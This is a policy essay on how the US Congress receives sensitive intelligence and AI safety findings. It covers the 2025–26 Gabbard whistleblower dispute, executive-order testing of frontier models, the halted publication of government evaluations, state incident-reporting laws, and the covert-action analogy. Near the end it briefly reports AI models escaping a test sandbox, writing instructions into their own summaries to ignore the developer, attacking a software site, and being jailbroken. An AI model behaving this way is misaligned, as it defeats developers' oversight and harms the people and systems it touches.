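An anonymous intelligence employee completed the complaint on 21 May 2025. It alleged that someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report for political purposes, and that an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed to report a potential crime for the same reason. Several newspapers reported that the case began with an intercepted call between two foreigners that mentioned someone close to President Trump. The Associated Press could not immediately confirm this (*Gabbard’s office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress*, 2026). Gabbard denied wrongdoing.

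The intelligence agencies' inspector general decided in June 2025 that the allegations would count as an "urgent concern" if true. A few days later she found that the allegation about restricting the report did not appear credible, and she still could not assess the one about the lawyers. Her successor wrote in February 2026 that he would probably not have treated the complaint as urgent.

Warner said the law required Gabbard to send the complaint to Congress within 21 days. Gabbard replied that this deadline applied only if the inspector general found a complaint both urgent and apparently credible, according to Reuters' *Gabbard Rejects Claims She Withheld Whistleblower Complaint from Congress* (2026). Her reading of the law seems stronger. But the whistleblower law also lets an employee take a complaint directly to the intelligence committees when the inspector general does not find it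 credible. The employee must first get the director's instructions for doing so securely.

The employee asked for those instructions on 6 June 2025. According to Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), a letter from the employee's lawyers, the inspector general's office then asked Gabbard's office about them at least monthly. Gabbard said nobody told her until 4 December that they were needed. Newsday reported that her office also blamed the government shutdown and a long legal review.

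She approved delivery of the complaint on 30 January 2026, and the eight got access in early February, more than eight months after the employee completed it. They had to read it and hand it back without taking notes. Much of the text was blacked out.

These conditions were strict but looser than usual for this kind of material. The inspector general told the committees that the agency behind the intelligence report, under guidance from its own security office, would ordinarily have limited it to oral briefings for the Gang of Eight. If the report did come from an intercepted call, it was intelligence collection, and the security office had in effect created an eight-member option that the law doesn't provide for collection.

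Some of the eight then asked for the intelligence report itself. Gabbard's office said it could not provide an unredacted copy "due to the assertion of executive privilege", the President's claimed right to keep certain communications confidential. Sen. Mark Warner and Rep. Jim Himes, both Democrats, called this unprecedented in a letter and asked who had asserted the privilege (Warner's office, *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint*, 2026).

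The claim of executive privilege was odd because the privilege usually protects a President's discussions with his advisers, while the report was apparently about two foreigners talking to each other. The Daily Beast's *Gabbard Uses Trumpy Privilege to Block Whistleblower Intel From Democrats* (2026) reports that Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the executive rarely uses the privilege against the Gang of Eight. If it can do so, even the eight have no assured access to the evidence behind what they are told.

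The employee still had no instructions for speaking to the full committees. When the employee's lawyer offered to meet legislators, Gabbard's office warned that the lawyer or his client could face criminal charges if they revealed classified information. Her office maintained that showing the complaint to the eight had satisfied its duty to Congress, even though the law gives whistleblowers a way to reach the full committees.

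### What Congress can do about it

Congress's strongest response is probably to refuse money. Cohen's threat worked reasonably well because it would have removed the flexibility Bush wanted in the CIA's reserve. Cooper argued that Congress could not make funding conditional on the President's giving up his constitutional discretion, but a President who spends money Congress has refused him is in a much weaker position than one who only withholds information. Legislators still need a majority willing to deny money to a programme that some of them like. After the February strikes on Iran, Warner called Congress "totally" irrelevant "because we've not used our power", NOTUS reported.

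Passing a new law is harder because a President can veto it, and Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto. The 79 senators who voted for Cohen's bill would have been enough in the Senate, but the House never voted on it. A stricter deadline would also need some consequence for missing it, such as automatically cutting off an operation's money if the executive has not told the committees about it in time.

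The Senate can also bargain over nominees. A single senator can slow a confirmation by placing a hold, which means refusing to let the Senate skip its lengthier procedures, and use the delay to demand documents or promises about notification. But the promises may not last. At his 1987 confirmation hearing to run the CIA, William Webster agreed that timely notice meant within a few days. A year later, as director, he said the proposed 48-hour law raised a "serious constitutional question".

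A committee can subpoena documents, but generally only if its chairman or a majority of its members agrees. In February 2026 Warner and Himes couldn't get a subpoena this way, because Republicans chaired both committees and had rejected the complaint. Rick Crawford, the House chairman, called the complaint an attempt to smear Gabbard, according to PBS. If both Democrats become chairmen in January 2027, as expected, they could subpoena the intelligence report themselves.

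If the administration again claimed executive privilege, Congress would have trouble enforcing a subpoena. It can refer an official for prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to bring the case and has long declined to prosecute officials who withhold material on the President's instructions. The alternative is a civil lawsuit, which can easily outlast a two-year Congress.

Courts rarely help with notification disputes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1997 that individual legislators usually cannot sue over a loss of power that belongs to Congress as a whole, so a suit by a member whom the President did not notify would probably fail. Judges also defer to the executive on military and diplomatic secrets. Cooper cited a 1948 decision in which the Supreme Court said it would be "intolerable" for courts to overturn executive decisions based on secret information they did not have.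 A raid will normally be over before a judge can consider a complaint, and nobody can sue over an operation they don't know about. The whistleblower may have a better case than any legislator because the statute gives employees their own right. The whistleblower's lawyers threatened to sue Gabbard on that basis.

That leaves publicity, which ended the silence over Iran-Contra and gave Congress the votes to demand reform. The Freedom of the Press Foundation credited front-page articles with forcing the release of the Gabbard complaint. This is less certain because the *Wall Street Journal* published its report on 2 February, three days after Gabbard approved delivery, although reporters may well have been asking about the complaint before then.

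## How do legislators learn of sensitive AI findings in 2026?

Members of Congress hear about sensitive AI findings mainly from the companies that build the models and from the press. No Gang of Eight procedure seems to exist for these findings. Section 3093 covers only covert action, and the executive order that set up the government's main testing scheme does not mention Congress. The White House could still brief the eight informally, as it sometimes does before a military attack, and outsiders might never know.

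### What the companies showed

In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. Anthropic was withholding its model Mythos Preview from the public because it could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws in software. OpenAI had chosen a tiered release for its new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. The briefings covered the danger to critical infrastructure and a memo in which the White House accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale. OpenAI said it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week.

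These briefings were nearly the opposite of a Gang of Eight notice, since they went to aides on a committee that deals with infrastructure security.

On 13 May Anthropic gave the committee's members a closed briefing with a live demonstration of Mythos. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos* reported that Bennie Thompson, the committee's top Democrat, could not attend, and neither could Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, who lead its cybersecurity subcommittee. Staff were due to give Ramirez an account of the briefing. Committee Democrats were asking Anthropic for a classified briefing.

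A demonstration lets legislators see a danger without an expert to explain it. That partly solves the problem Jay Rockefeller had in 2003, when he could not judge a surveillance programme without a technician beside him. At another briefing in April, members of the same committee watched models with their safeguards disabled give instructions for carrying out a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, afterwards called it "very scary".

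But the company decides what to demonstrate. In May, Anthropic was on a Pentagon blacklist and had been working to get federal agencies access to Mythos. A committee aide said the demonstration had "reinforced the urgency" of getting the most advanced American models to federal agencies. The aide may well have been right, but the conclusion also suited Anthropic very well. Another attendee told CyberScoop that members mostly wanted to know how to preserve the American lead in computing power and whether the government was using Mythos.

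A company is much less likely to volunteer a failure that could delay its next release. In the hypothetical case of the model that attacks water-plant controllers, the developer would have good reason to brief Congress after the five-week repair, when it could present the episode as a success. Legislators who wanted to warn the water plants would need to know about the problem before the repair was finished.

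Legislators have also invited outsiders. In *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, Stan (2026) reported plans for a bipartisan session on 16 September with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the software site Hugging Face. Someone like Cotra is valuable because she has seen evidence from inside a company without being its employee, though an outside investigator normally sees only what the company allows.

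Some critics oppose private sessions altogether. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) criticised the nine closed "AI Insight Forums" that Chuck Schumer organised for senators in 2023. They wrote that technology executives got exceptional access to senators and that the Senate released no comprehensive record of the discussions. They also blamed the closed sessions for the later failure of some AI bills. That claim is less convincing, since plenty of bills fail after public hearings too, and Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Their complaint about the missing record is stronger, because if an executive privately tells senators that a model is safe and it turns out not to be, nobody can hold him to what he said.

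### What the executive order provides

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

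The order also called for a voluntary framework for developers to ask the government whether an unfinished model meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The order bars reading this part as authority for compulsory licensing.

The order lets agencies share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". It also directs a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs with the AI industry and the operators of critical infrastructure. In the invented case, a water company might therefore get a warning under the order, but no committee or legislator would, because the order does not require anyone to inform Congress and names no congressional recipient.

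Existing law still applies and may help the intelligence committees. Section 3092 requires the NSA, among other agencies, to keep both committees informed of its intelligence activities. If testing a company's model for usefulness in cyberattacks counts as an intelligence activity, the committees have a right to know about it. But the NSA also has a large cybersecurity directorate, and the agency's lawyers could plausibly argue that checking a commercial product for dangers is defensive work rather than an intelligence activity. The section offers little help to the Homeland Security committees, even though they oversee the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps run the tests.

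The classified tests also cover only cyber capabilities. If a government tester found that a model could help someone make a pathogen, or that it had deceived its developer, the finding would fall outside the benchmarking process.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days proved too short. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, pointed out that nobody knows what happens if the 30 days run out while the government and the developer still disagree. In the water-plant case, the repair takes 35 days, so the two would have a real reason to disagree. The Brennan Center also called Congress "missing in action" and noted that only Congress could create and fund an independent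 testing authority.

Officials finished the framework in August and presented it to leading AI companies at the White House on the 4th. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the companies in the room agreed to it, but that the administration did not plan to publish it. Reports suggested that it covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks. Nolan's source said the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". It appeared to leave out models that anyone can download, even though these include the Chinese models that most worry Washington.

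Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since a developer could train a model to pass a published test, and an attacker could use the questions as a list of things to try. It is much harder to see why the government should also hide the rules about which officials review a model and what happens if they dislike the result. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group in Washington, wrote that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework. By then several companies had known its terms for more than a month, and it isn't clear that any legislator had read them.

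### The testing centre stops publishing

Until June, legislators could learn what government testers had found simply by reading their reports. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the Commerce Department, which said CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead "unclassified evaluations" of AI capabilities. Any of the 535 voting members of Congress could read a published evaluation without a secure room, and so could their staff, including aides usually excluded from restricted briefings.

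In early June, Trump administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations while officials put the new executive order into effect. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the instruction, citing unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the story. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

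The White House gave no reason of its own. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* only that carrying out the President's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". Security is a reasonable explanation for withholding some details, but the instruction may also have been part of a dispute over who tests AI models, since some officials thought the order had handed CAISI's existing work to a new group.

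CAISI had already become harder to track. In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website that described testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Despite the halt, in July the government's website carried a preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by CAISI and its British counterpart. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. So officials could still publish an unwelcome result about a model's cyber capabilities when they wanted to. One exception doesn't prove that officials were favouring American companies, but a legislator would be right to ask why a Chinese developer's failure was safe to describe in public if an American developer's was not.

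The centre's independence weakened during the autumn. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report there informally.

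Some people told AP that being closer to the President could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It now gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. But the arrangement is awkward for Congress. If the White House wanted to play down an AI finding, it would now be closer to the people who made it, and legislators would have no published evaluation to compare with the official account.

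### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department acted on a sensitive AI finding by directing Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

The government did not disclose the problem at first. According to the Brennan Center, officials had apparently acted because another company told them about a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software vulnerabilities. The finding therefore seems to have come from outside the government's own tests, and the classified process the order called for could hardly have started by then.

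The department and Anthropic negotiated in private for eighteen days. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of trusted partners on 26 June, and the department lifted the last restrictions on 30 June.

This is probably the best real example of what a confidential channel to Congress would be for. The loophole was dangerous to describe while it was open. But the government had used export control powers granted by Congress to force Anthropic to withdraw its products, and legislators had good reason to ask whether the response was proportionate. They might also have wanted to rule out the possibility that Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon, which had been going on since the winter, had influenced the decision. The Brennan Center reported questions about this, and the administration's allies denied it. A legislator could not sensibly take a side without seeing the finding, preferably with an engineer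 to explain how serious the loophole was.

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about the episode seven weeks later. Their letter, which Senator Schiff's office (2026) published, referred to "an undisclosed national security concern later described as a narrow jailbreak finding". A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The senators evidently did not think the administration had kept Congress properly informed. They wrote that it is essential for the executive to keep Congress "fully apprised of its actions and procedures" when it uses powers that Congress has delegated.

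### What legislators asked for

That letter was one of several requests that legislators made between June and October.

| Date | Who asked | What they wanted | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Senator Ted Budd (R) | CAISI to keep publishing where possible | The centre was not publishing in November |
| 3 August | Senators Gillibrand, Schiff, Warner, Coons and Kelly (D) | An unclassified account of how the government restricts models, with a classified annex if necessary | The testing framework was still unpublished in October |
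| 13 August | Representative Ro Khanna (D) | The reasons for the publication halt, by 1 September | The centre had no permanent head in November |
| 14 September | Senator Chuck Schumer (D) | A classified briefing for all senators | No known report that it took place |
| October | Two Democratic senators | Answers about industry influence on the unpublished framework | No known public reply |

Budd's request was the most modest. In the letter, which Senator Budd's office (2026) released, he asked Cairncross and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He praised the NSA's expertise and agreed with the administration's efforts to secure critical infrastructure. He argued mainly that CAISI's published work helps American researchers and warns businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. Although Budd belongs to the President's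 party, he seems to have learned of the halt from the press, since he wrote in response to "reports" of it and his first footnote cites the *Wall Street Journal*.

The five senators asked for the most, sending nine questions to six officials, including the secretaries of state, the Treasury and commerce, and requesting an answer within 30 days of receipt. They asked which laws the government was relying on, what standards it used, who was responsible for the decisions, and how a company could contest them. The number of addressees suggests that even well-placed senators did not know who was in charge.

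They also proposed a sensible format, the classified annex, which is the secret part of a report whose main text is public. In the water-plant case, the main text could report the failure and the repair under way, and the annex could contain the recipe.

Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, was the most direct about the halt. In his letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), he asked Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, for the specific justification for blocking CAISI's reports. He also complained that the centre no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under the administration's AI plan, the centre was supposed to study both and publish evaluations "as appropriate", so the halt was hindering the President's own policy.

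Schumer asked for a briefing in which senior officials would explain to all 100 senators how they were testing powerful models, restricting technology transfers to China and preparing for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reported that Congress had returned from recess that day to urgent warnings from inside the AI industry, seven weeks before an election.

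Schumer and Mark Warner, one of the five senators who wrote in August, are both members of the Gang of Eight, but neither asked for a restricted briefing. Schumer wanted a briefing for the whole Senate, and Warner signed a public letter that asked for as much of the answer as possible to be unclassified. Perhaps they had already heard something in private and could not use it. They were also Democrats in an election year, who gained more from a public demand than from a private one. But they were better placed than almost anyone to ask for a restricted briefing if one had been enough for their purposes.

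Todd Young of Indiana, a Republican, also pressed the White House for more oversight and warned that AI-enabled attacks could hit hospitals and electric grids (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). On 6 October, Gold (2026) reported the two Democratic senators' letter about industry influence (*Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

It isn't publicly known whether the administration answered any of these letters. If it did, the answers seem to have changed little. When AP asked the White House about CAISSI in November, it received a general statement about the President's new Super Intelligence Force, which Trump had set up to keep the United States dominant in AI. Schumer's briefing probably did not happen, because it would be hard to gather 100 senators for a classified session on such a prominent subject without a reporter noticing.

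Letters like these are weak because officials can ignore them. All the letter-writers except Budd were also in the minority, so they had little chance of following up with a subpoena before January.

### Bills that could create a duty to report

Senators from both parties spent September discussing a bill on the most serious AI risks. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), it would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test its products. Negotiators also discussed a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a model's release. The talks involved John Thune, the Republican leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democratic negotiator, among others.

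These powers would produce many more AI findings, which would reportedly go to the commerce secretary. Reuters mentioned no duty to pass them on to Congress. Without one, legislators would depend on the secretary's goodwill, much as they now depend on the White House's. A court case over a blocked release might reveal more, although a judge could seal the evidence.

Among other proposals, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would put oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan told *Fortune* that the subject "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Civilian control would make it easier to publish results and harder to justify confining them to a few leaders. Another House bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down. The Congressional Research Service also listed a bill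 to require evaluation of certain models before release, and a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with rules on transparency and security testing.

Congress could also add a reporting duty to an annual defence or intelligence authorisation act. The 2010 limits on restricted covert action notices became law that way. A short reporting clause in a large bill is difficult for a President to veto, because he would lose the rest of the bill too. A separate AI law would be easier to veto, and Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate.

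Any bill that imposed the duty would have to name a recipient, and no committee is the obvious choice. AI affects national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, which fall under different committees. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado has proposed a select committee on AI to bring the work together, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Chris Van Hollen supported the idea, and Ron Wyden wanted to see the details. Cruz said that taking the subject away from his committee and others "makes no sense".

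Cruz has an interest in saying so, but a new committee would also take months to find members, hire staff and get them security clearances. Congress accepted that delay in the 1970s when it created the intelligence committees. Meanwhile, Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee, plans early hearings after a congressional watchdog's covert tests of chatbots, as CBS News reported in *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026).

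### The state route

California already has a written rule for passing sensitive AI reports to legislators. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

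The office or the state's attorney general may then send the report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The reports are exempt from California's public records law.

This arrangement is looser than the Gang of Eight because the law does not limit the reports to a fixed group of leaders, and officials could in principle send one to the whole Legislature. But the law says only that officials "may" share reports, and it gives no legislator a right to see a particular one. From 2027 the office must also send the Legislature an annual summary that combines the incidents and leaves out names. Legislators will be able to tell from it whether incidents are becoming more common, but probably not which company to question.

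SB 53 is also narrow in scope. Its critical safety incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer outside a test. The hypothetical water-plant finding would not normally count, because the attack code came from a federal test and had not hurt anyone. Large developers must separately send the office confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally, but only staff with a specific need to know may see them.

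New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, while California usually allows 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and publish its own annual report. The shorter deadline will get information to officials while it is still useful, but developers with three days to investigate will sometimes report things that prove wrong.

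A member of Congress could benefit from either law if state officials chose to share what they received. California's law expressly allows them to send incident reports to the federal government. But Congress might cut off this source of information before it has been used much, because a provision of the Senate measure under discussion in September would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks.

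## How far does an AI finding resemble a covert action?

An AI finding resembles a covert action in that people could get hurt if some of the details became public. The two differ in most other ways that affect whom to tell in Congress.

### Whose secret, and whose conduct

The government creates the secret of a covert action, which gives the President a good deal of control over who in Congress knows.

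AI findings more often start inside a company. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI developers, companies that AI agents had breached, and government evaluators. A President could try to confine the evaluators' results to eight legislators, but he would have little power over the researchers or the companies. A developer, for example, can brief any legislators it chooses about its own model.

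The government may also know less than the company does. According to GovAI, California officials said the July attack on Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, although OpenAI did notify the European Union. If a developer kept a finding to itself, a law that only required the President to tell the Gang of Eight would not bring that finding to Congress.

The administration is trying to close this gap. In October the leaders of the President's Super Intelligence Force warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). One of those leaders, Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Any notice to Congress would depend on that first report from the company,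 a step with no counterpart in covert action law.

The officials who brief Congress on a covert action are also responsible for it, so they have an obvious motive to make it sound sensible. When they pass on an AI finding, the failure it describes is usually someone else's. That should make them more candid, but they may still want to protect the administration. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the task force would leave the industry with the main responsibility for managing risks, so a serious failure at a developer could embarrass the administration too. When officials act on a finding, as when the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend foreign access to two models in June, Congress needs to check their decision as well as the company's conduct.

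The President also has a weaker constitutional claim to control who learns of an AI finding. Charles Cooper's 1986 defence of not telling Congress about the Iran arms sales relied on the President's powers over diplomacy and intelligence. Testing a commercial product domestically looks much more like regulating commerce, which the Constitution assigns to Congress.

### What the government may classify

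Under President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), officials can classify what federal testers discover if it concerns a listed subject, such as weapons of mass destruction or the vulnerabilities of systems that matter to national security, and its release could damage national security. They usually can't classify a company's own test result, and receiving a copy probably doesn't change that.

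The same jailbreak could be a state secret if a federal tester finds it, but private business information if the company's engineer finds it first. In the second case, the executive branch can't use clearance rules to exclude a committee's technical adviser from a briefing, but it may have made promises to the developer. President Trump's June executive order makes early access to unreleased models subject to nondisclosure and intellectual-property terms (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). An official bound by such terms might hesitate to show the results to a legislator, and the order doesn't address disclosure to Congress.

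The classification rules also forbid officials from classifying information to hide a violation of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. If officials significantly doubt that information needs to be classified, they must leave it unclassified.

### How long, and how many

Disclosing a covert action can remain dangerous for decades because the people who helped are still alive, whereas a software flaw stops being dangerous once users have installed the repair. Classification rules let an official set secrecy to end on a date or when a particular event occurs. In the invented case of the model that attacks water-plant controllers, that event could be the developer completing its repair after 35 days, but covert action law would not require the President to reconsider a restricted notice for 180 days.

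Some AI findings stay sensitive much longer than that. Once a model has been publicly released for download, nobody can recall the copies, so a method of stripping out its safeguards will work on those copies for as long as people run them.

There are also probably far more AI findings than covert actions. OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*, which relayed an Axios report. Many happened in tests designed to make models misbehave, and most are probably trivial. But if there were 30,000 and only one in a thousand deserved a notice to Congress, the Gang of Eight would still receive 30 notices, all about events the developers' employees already knew about.

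### Stopping an operation or passing a law

A President can end a covert action with one order, so objections from eight senior politicians who can reach him may do some good. An AI finding calls for engineers and agencies to repair the model and help whoever it has harmed, which they can do without the eight legislators. For example, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, said in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) that officials then told the company to help the affected bodies patch their systems.

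Congress's own job is mostly to decide whether to require developers to test for such failures, report them or pay for the damage. That takes a general law, which the Gang of Eight can't pass by itself.

The analogy would fit best if an intelligence agency learned of a flaw in a model and wanted to keep it unfixed for use against a foreign government. The government would then be keeping the flaw secret for its own operation while leaving the public at risk. If the agency used the flaw only to collect intelligence, section 3092 would entitle both full intelligence committees to hear about it. The President could limit notice to the Gang of Eight only if the flaw were part of a covert action.

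### Sorting findings by the harm they could do

Officials can avoid much of the difficulty by separating the dangerous detail from the conclusion. When only a small part of a document is secret, the classification rules already tell them to put that part in a separate addendum whenever practicable. The release times below are rough estimates of how long each danger lasts and are not set by law.

| Kind of finding | Detail to protect | Conclusion legislators need | Possible release |
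|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched software flaws and working attack methods | The prompts, the code and the location of the flaw | What is exposed, how often the attack works and who is repairing it | Conclusion when a repair is available; detail weeks or months later, once most users have installed it |
| Biological or chemical detail | Recipes, laboratory steps and the prompts that produced them | How much the model helps, and how skilled the user must be | Conclusion once safeguards improve; detail perhaps never |
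| Weaknesses in a developer's own security | The way in and where the model is stored | Whether a thief could take the model, or already has | Conclusion after the repair; detail once the company has replaced the system |
| Trade secrets | Model design and training methods | The safety result, without the engineering | Conclusion at once; detail when it loses its commercial value |
| The fact that an incident occurred | Victims' private information and any flaw still open | What happened, when, and who was harmed | Within days |
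| Evidence that a model deceives or exceeds its instructions | Test questions and monitoring methods still in use | What the model did, in what conditions and how often | Conclusion within days or weeks; test questions when testers retire them |

A restricted briefing makes the most sense when the finding is an unpatched flaw. Even the finding's conclusion can help attackers, because naming the vulnerable controller shows them where to look. But the secrecy only needs to last until the flaw is fixed. Until then, the people who need the technical detail are mostly outside Congress, at the developer and in the Treasury-led clearinghouse that is supposed to coordinate repairs.

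A dangerous biological method can't be patched like a software flaw, so its details may need to stay secret for longer. The classification rules usually cap secrecy at 25 years but make an exception for the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Legislators need to know how people perform with and without the model, not the details of the method. Suppose 9 of 30 untrained volunteers complete a difficult laboratory step with the model's help, and 3 of 30 complete it with only a search engine. A member could see from these invented figures that the model may matter, without knowing what the step was. Officials might reasonably delay naming the model until its developer has tightened the safeguards, but waiting is less useful if anyone can download the model.

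Reports on a developer's security are dangerous to keep as well as to publish. The Congressional Research Service warned that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. Copies in Congress could attract them too, so it is better to give most members only the conclusion.

Protecting trade secrets is a poor reason to limit a briefing to eight leaders. Publishing those secrets would mainly hurt the company's shareholders, and legislators can learn that a safeguard failed without learning how the company trained the model.

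Secrecy is hardest to justify for the mere fact that an incident occurred. In September OpenAI disclosed six incidents and began a new process for reporting them (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). It plans to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*), though cases involving other organisations can take longer. If a developer with a reputation to protect thinks it can publish this quickly, the government will have trouble arguing that disclosure is generally dangerous.

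But OpenAI's promise is voluntary, and the company decides which cases are ready. The oldest of the six cases dated from October 2025. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledged some earlier incidents only after other people reported them.

Evidence of deception is harder to separate into details and a conclusion. One of OpenAI's six reports described an unreleased model that wrote instructions into 27 summaries of its own work, including some to ignore messages from its developer. Publishing this did no obvious harm. Legislators would most want to know how common such behaviour is, but OpenAI said the reports should not be taken as evidence of that.

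Even a frequency can be misleading without details of the test. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape from a sandbox, a closed testing environment, in 1.5% of test runs, but the tests were adversarial and the model couldn't complete the task without escaping. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, told the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that evaluators must look at every step an agent took, since a correct final answer can hide a huge mistake. Congress therefore needs more detail about this kind of finding, and people who can interpret it. A short oral briefing for eight party and intelligence leaders would be one of the worst ways to provide that detail.

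### A covert action law for the government's own AI

The best-known attempt to adapt covert action law to AI is *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (2023) by Ashley Deeks, a law professor who had recently worked as a National Security Council lawyer. It proposed a statute for high-risk AI that American military and intelligence agencies use themselves. The statute would cover a weapon that can fire without a human decision, but not a company's chatbot with a dangerous flaw.

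It would apply to tools that pose a significant risk to life or that could seriously damage diplomatic or military relations if they became known. Her examples include systems that could start an armed conflict by themselves and systems that lead directly to decisions to detain people.

Before an agency used such a tool, the President would have to sign an "AI Determination". This would describe the tool, name the agencies allowed to use it, and state that its use was necessary for national security, appeared lawful and was worth the risk. The President would then have to notify certain congressional committees within a short time and keep them informed of significant failures and changes. If this took too much of the President's time, Cabinet-level officials could sign instead. Deeks once calls the document an "AI finding", but it is an authorisation, like a presidential finding, and not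 a test result.

Deeks borrowed the signature and the duty to report, but her article proposes sending the notices to committees, with no eight-member exception. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she wrote that if Congress could not agree on a full framework, it should at least require the executive to report on its use of national security AI.

In the podcast *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), Deeks argued that regular questions from Congress could improve AI systems. If legislators keep asking why a system chose one target over another, officials have a reason to buy systems that can give some explanation. She admitted that the explanation might be made up.

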